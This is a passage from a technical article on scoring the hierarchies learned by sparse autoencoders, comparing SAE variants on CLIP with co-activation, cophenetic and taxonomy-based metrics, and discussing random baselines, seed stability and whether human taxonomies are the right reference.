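| Sibling similarity | How similar the children of one parent are | 0.58 to 0.85 on CLIP |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is | not given |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent fires at least as strongly as the child when both are active | 0.5 |
| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child is active when the parent is | not given |
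| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent fires more strongly when its children do | not given |

The last score is designed to detect soft absorption, where a parent weakens as its child grows stronger. For a parent $p$ with children $C(p)$ it is

$$s_{cc}(p)=\rho\Big(f_p(x),\ \max_{c\in C(p)}f_c(x)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all inputs on which at least one child fires. The average was above zero for every kind of SAE, but each kind also had many parents with a negative correlation.

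### Where the scores conflict

On CLIP, the SAE with the best reconstruction had no hierarchy at all:

| SAE | Unexplained variance | Features in graph | Edges | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SAE | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 0.107 | 1,012 | 1,683 | 0.220 |
| TopK | 0.110 | 2,120 | 3,011 | 0.187 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.112 | 3,341 | 6,170 | 0.252 |
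| H-SAE | 0.115 | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0.077 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.136 | 974 | 2,641 | 0.022 |

MP-SAE also had the best reconstruction on the other two encoders. Grandien and colleagues think its graph is empty because, once MP-SAE has used an animal feature, it works only on what remains of the input, so it is less likely to pick another feature with a similar direction. Parent and child features then rarely fire together, and the coverage test finds no edges. The empty graph therefore doesn't prove that MP-SAE lacks general and specific features.

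A different edge test, based on the cosine similarity of activations, did produce an MP-SAE graph of about 504 features. Its activation dominance was 0.94, but its activation implication was only 0.12. The parent was usually stronger when both features fired, but it did not fire on 88% of the inputs where the child did. Reporting only activation dominance would make this graph look excellent.

H-SAE has the reverse problem. Its children can fire only when their parents do, so its co-activation is consistent by design. Yet its hierarchical abstractness was close to zero, far below the chance level of 0.5. Taken literally, this score means nearly every parent is more specific than its child. A better explanation, from Grandien and colleagues, is that many child features have no coherent meaning. A feature that fires on unrelated images has low monosemanticity, and the abstractness score can't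 distinguish it from a general concept. One parent responded to images of the environment and pollution, while its children had no clear connection to either. These SAEs were trained on images, so the result may not apply to H-SAEs trained on text.

The two Matryoshka designs also differ. The one with nested dictionaries had the second-highest cophenetic correlation, but its monosemanticity and abstractness were close to chance. The TopK SAE had a lower cophenetic correlation but did well on abstractness and sibling similarity. It did poorly on co-activation because parents and children often fired at inconsistent strengths, and parents often fired without any of their children.

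The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity looks best overall, with the deepest graph and the highest refinement frequency among the graphs inferred from activations. But about 1,700 of its features on CLIP fired together with a sibling on more than half of the inputs where either fired. Some of these may be near-duplicates, which would raise sibling similarity without adding concepts. A one-to-one matching to a taxonomy would leave one of each duplicate pair unmatched, so this SAE's lead might shrink or disappear under a metric that penalizes extra features.

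Grandien and colleagues suggest choosing scores based on the intended use. Someone who wants to browse a network's concepts should look mainly at monosemanticity, abstractness and sibling similarity. Someone who wants to steer a model by changing a parent and its children together should also look for good co-activation, but only after checking that the hierarchy makes sense.

### How far to trust these scores

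Grandien and colleagues checked three of their scores by applying them to the ImageNet hierarchy itself, treating each class as a feature that is either on or off. Monosemanticity averaged 0.69, abstractness 0.94 and sibling similarity 0.86. A correct hierarchy therefore scores well, although about 6% of its edges fail the abstractness test. The four co-activation scores need real activations, so class labels can't usefully test them.

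This check doesn't show that a false hierarchy would score badly. Scoring a copy of ImageNet with its classes shuffled would help test that. A false hierarchy might do well on sibling similarity, since random pairs of H-SAE features on CLIP had a similarity of 0.85, almost the same as true siblings in ImageNet. A sibling similarity of 0.85 would therefore be no better than chance for H-SAE, though it would be well above the chance level of 0.61 for a TopK SAE.

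The rankings were fairly robust to how the graph was built. Changing the coverage threshold mainly affected graph size, activation implication and conditional correlation, and left the order of the SAEs mostly the same. Skipping the pruning steps gave larger graphs with lower monosemanticity and refinement frequency, especially for TopK. Replacing coverage with cosine similarity weakened the co-activation scores but preserved the main trends. But all these tests used the same seven scores, so they don't show whether a comparison with a taxonomy would be equally robust.

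The cophenetic correlations should be interpreted with more caution. Grandien and colleagues adapted the measure by correlating the depth of two leaves' lowest common ancestor with the similarity of the images that activate those leaves. They also give reasons why clustering metrics transfer poorly to feature graphs. Every node in a feature graph is a concept, whereas a dendrogram's leaves are data points and its inner nodes only mark where groups merge. A feature graph can also have many disconnected parts and nodes with several parents, and its edges represent generality rather than similarity.

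Shallow graphs cause a further problem. In H-SAE, each of the 5,776 leaves has 15 siblings, so only 0.26% of leaf pairs share a parent. All other pairs meet at an artificial root. When ancestor depth takes only two values, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\bar s_{sib}-\bar s_{other}}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs that are siblings, $\bar s$ is average similarity and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of similarity over all pairs. The square root is only 0.051 for H-SAE. If the calculation covers every pair of leaves, a correlation of 0.077 means that siblings are about 1.5 standard deviations more similar than other pairs. That could still be a small difference in absolute terms, because all of H-SAE's features have similar images. But 0.077 isn't directly comparable with 0.252 from a graph with fewer leaves and a different share of siblings.

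### A shuffled baseline and a flat one

A raw score against a taxonomy is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. One baseline keeps the shape of the learned tree and shuffles its leaf names. The documentation for *cor_bakers_gamma*, a dendextend function for comparing dendrograms, suggests doing this many times to get a p-value. *Identifying the ligated amino acid of archaeal tRNAs* gives an example with 1,000 shuffles. The measure was a rank correlation between the stages at which pairs of leaves join in two trees, and 95% of the shuffled values fell between −0.08 and 0.109, so a correlation of 0.1 would have been no evidence of similarity.

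B is small enough to work out exactly. It has two places for species under bird, two directly under mammal and two under carnivore, so there are 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90 different ways to fill them. Of the 15 pairs of places, one meets at bird, one at carnivore, five at mammal and eight at animal. In R, the corresponding numbers of species pairs are 3, 1, 2 and 9. Each pair of species is equally likely to land in each pair of places, so the average number of correct LCAs is

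$$\frac{1\cdot3+1\cdot1+5\cdot2+8\cdot9}{15}=5.73$$

We can do the same for other scores:

| | B | Average of B's 90 arrangements | Arrangements at least as good as B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA agreement, out of 15 | 10 | 5.73 | 3 | 9 |
| RF distance | 4 | 5.73 | 12 | 3 |
| Ancestor-pair F1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.50 |

B's LCA agreement and ancestor-pair F1 are the best its shape allows, and only 3% of arrangements equal them. Its RF distance is less convincing, because 13% of arrangements score as well. B's only correct cluster is dog and cat, and either of its two-species clusters could match that pair by luck. Small groups are generally easier to match by chance. *Robinson Foulds*, a guide to the metric, gives an example with eight leaves in which a split into two groups of four has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the reference tree, while a split into groups of two and six has a 1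 in 7 chance.

The ancestor-pair baseline is surprisingly high because 10 of R's 18 ancestor pairs stay correct however we shuffle the species. Six of these pairs link a species to "animal", and the other four link inner nodes to each other. Random arrangements of B average 0.76, which is higher than A's score and slightly higher than the 0.73 C gets when unmatched features count as errors.

The other baseline is a flat hierarchy, with every leaf directly under the root. Hierarchy A is already flat, so shuffling its species never changes its score. The flat baseline is harder to beat than the shuffled one on RF distance and LCA agreement but easier on ancestor-pair F1, so a study should report both baselines.

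We can also rescale a score so that the average shuffle gets 0 and a perfect match gets 1:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{shuffled average}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{shuffled average}}$$

B then scores 0.46 on LCA agreement, 0.30 on RF distance and 0.77 on ancestor-pair F1. A scores 0 on all three, so this correction removes A's advantage over B on raw RF distance. Even a perfect score on six species is limited evidence, because the species can be arranged on R's shape in only 60 distinct ways and a random shuffle would score perfectly one time in 60.

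### Random dictionaries of the same size

Shuffling the names tests how the matched features are arranged but not the features themselves. A larger dictionary has more chances to match each concept, so comparisons also need to control for dictionary size.

*PhysSAE* (2026) compares the similarity of features across training runs with the similarity of two random dictionaries of the same size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control. They trained SAEs on language models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values while the rest learned. These restricted SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

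Their tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, also show why reconstruction is a poor way to choose a dictionary. In the more realistic setting, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

The equivalent control for a hierarchy would be to run a partly random SAE through the whole procedure, including matching, graph building and scoring. If it gets nearly the same score as the trained SAE, the score is not good evidence that training found the taxonomy.

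Dictionaries of the same size can produce graphs of different sizes. Grandien and colleagues gave every SAE about 6,144 features, but the non-empty CLIP graphs contained from 974 to 6,137 of them. Luo and colleagues exclude from their hierarchy the 20% of candidate features with the weakest parents, which probably raises the average quality of the remaining edges. Comparing precision at the same number of edges would be fairer, for example by keeping the 1,000 strongest edges in each graph.

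Comparing dictionaries only on the concepts that all of them contain can hide differences between them. In the worked example, that would leave only "animal" and the six species, so R, A, B and C would become the same flat tree and all three dictionaries would get a perfect score. A better rule is to use the same leaves for every dictionary, count missing inner concepts against recall, and report the share of concepts that each dictionary contains.

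### Seeds and thresholds

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports an experiment with 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close counterpart in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. If the two features joined by an edge reappeared independently, about 56% of edges would have a counterpart in another SAE.

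The unstable features fired less often and had less effect on reconstruction, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. A species or object hierarchy might therefore be more stable than the average suggests. Grandien and colleagues found little variation in graph size across three seeds, but the graphs may not have had the same edges. If two dictionaries have similar scores, researchers should compare the difference with the variation between seeds.

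The coverage threshold can matter just as much. In the worked example, the bird feature is active on 85% of the duck feature's inputs and the mammal feature on 91%. Assuming that the animal feature is active on all of them, B changes as follows:

| Threshold | Parents of duck | RF distance | LCA agreement | Ancestor-pair F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | bird and mammal | 2 | 12/15 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | mammal | 4 | 10/15 | 0.94 |
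| 0.95 | animal | 2 | 13/15 | 0.97 |

B does worst at the middle threshold, 0.90, which is also the only one of the three where A, with an RF distance of 3, beats it. A researcher who used only 0.90 would report a reversal that disappears when the threshold is raised or lowered slightly.

*Features have life history. And we should care* describes a more careful way to choose edges. The threshold varies between graphs to control how many edges would appear by chance. Each edge must also appear in at least 80% of random resamples of the data, and its two features must fire together more than twice as often as they would if they were independent. The last rule still allows some parents that fire too often. The meaningless feature that Cao and colleagues found on 20% of tokens would pass as the parent of any feature that fires only when it does, because the two would fire together five times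 as often as if they were independent.

Any of A, B or C can rank first depending on the metric, so researchers should choose the metric before they see the results. *PhysSAE* wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record before training the networks for its final test. The same approach would work for comparing dictionaries.

### Which metric answers which question

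| Question | Suitable score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dictionary contain the taxonomy's concepts? | Share of concepts matched on new inputs | The share for a random SAE of the same size |
| Are the learned relations true? | Ancestor-pair precision on matched features | Recall at the same threshold |
| How much of the taxonomy's structure is present? | Ancestor-pair recall without the root | Share of concepts matched |
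| Do the two hierarchies group the same leaves? | RF with partial credit, or triplet distance | Flat and shuffled baselines |
| Do broad classes stay together? | Dendrogram purity | The flat baseline and several cuts |
| How many corrections would the hierarchy need? | Unrestricted edit distance | The cost of an unmatched feature |
| Do parents fire when their children do? | Activation implication | The threshold for drawing edges |

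For a general comparison, ancestor-pair precision and recall seem the best default. They allow a feature to have several parents, tolerate skipped levels and separate false relations from missing ones. On matched features, A and C have no false relations, and C also has all the true ones. C is therefore the best of the three unless its extra features are themselves a problem. Someone who needs a clean copy of R might reasonably prefer B, which needs only one feature moved.

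### Is a human taxonomy the right standard?

A network may organise the world differently from people, so a low score against WordNet could reflect different concepts rather than a bad dictionary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts and that we need new words for the machines' concepts. They expect the difference to grow as machines surpass people. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Researchers extracted concepts from it that no existing list of chess concepts would have contained, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

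*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats only some concepts as having a natural human description. It notes that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand.

There is some evidence that the features most important to a network can fit poorly into any ordinary taxonomy. *Features have life history. And we should care* reports an experiment on 51 long-lasting features in Pythia-160M. Removing the 32 with clear meanings barely changed the model's predictions, while removing the other 19 increased its prediction error by 0.91 nats, although the uncertainty was large (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 responded to things like broken characters and web-page separators, which people can describe but which have no sensible place in WordNet.

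The objection is strongest against metrics that count every unmatched feature as an error. It is much weaker if the evaluator leaves those features out and reports their number. The score then covers only the concepts that the network and the taxonomy share. Finding a network's unfamiliar concepts requires recognising the familiar ones, and matching features to a taxonomy is one way to do that.

A high score is also easier to interpret than a low one. If a network never saw the taxonomy during training and its hierarchy scores clearly above the random baselines, the agreement needs an explanation. Olson and colleagues found a modest example of such agreement in 90 features that match whole ImageNet categories. A low score could come from a poor dictionary, a bad matching, the wrong taxonomy or a real difference in concepts.

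Even a good match between a feature and a human concept can be misleading. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers tend to see human concepts in networks, and that a "sentiment" feature may differ systematically from human sentiment. This is a reason to report how well each feature matches its concept, not only whether it passes a cutoff.

Using several taxonomies would help too. A feature for animals that live in water matches no branch of a species tree but might fit an ecological classification. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet may not be the best taxonomy of visual concepts and suggest trying others, including some from studies of human perception. A study should report results for every taxonomy it tries, because reporting only the best fit would again risk selecting a match by chance.

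Scores that don't use a reference taxonomy avoid part of the objection. Grandien and colleagues measure similarity with the embeddings of the network they are studying, so a hierarchy can score well even if a taxonomist would find its groupings odd. But they also require each node to be a concept that people can understand, and some of the network's own concepts may not be.
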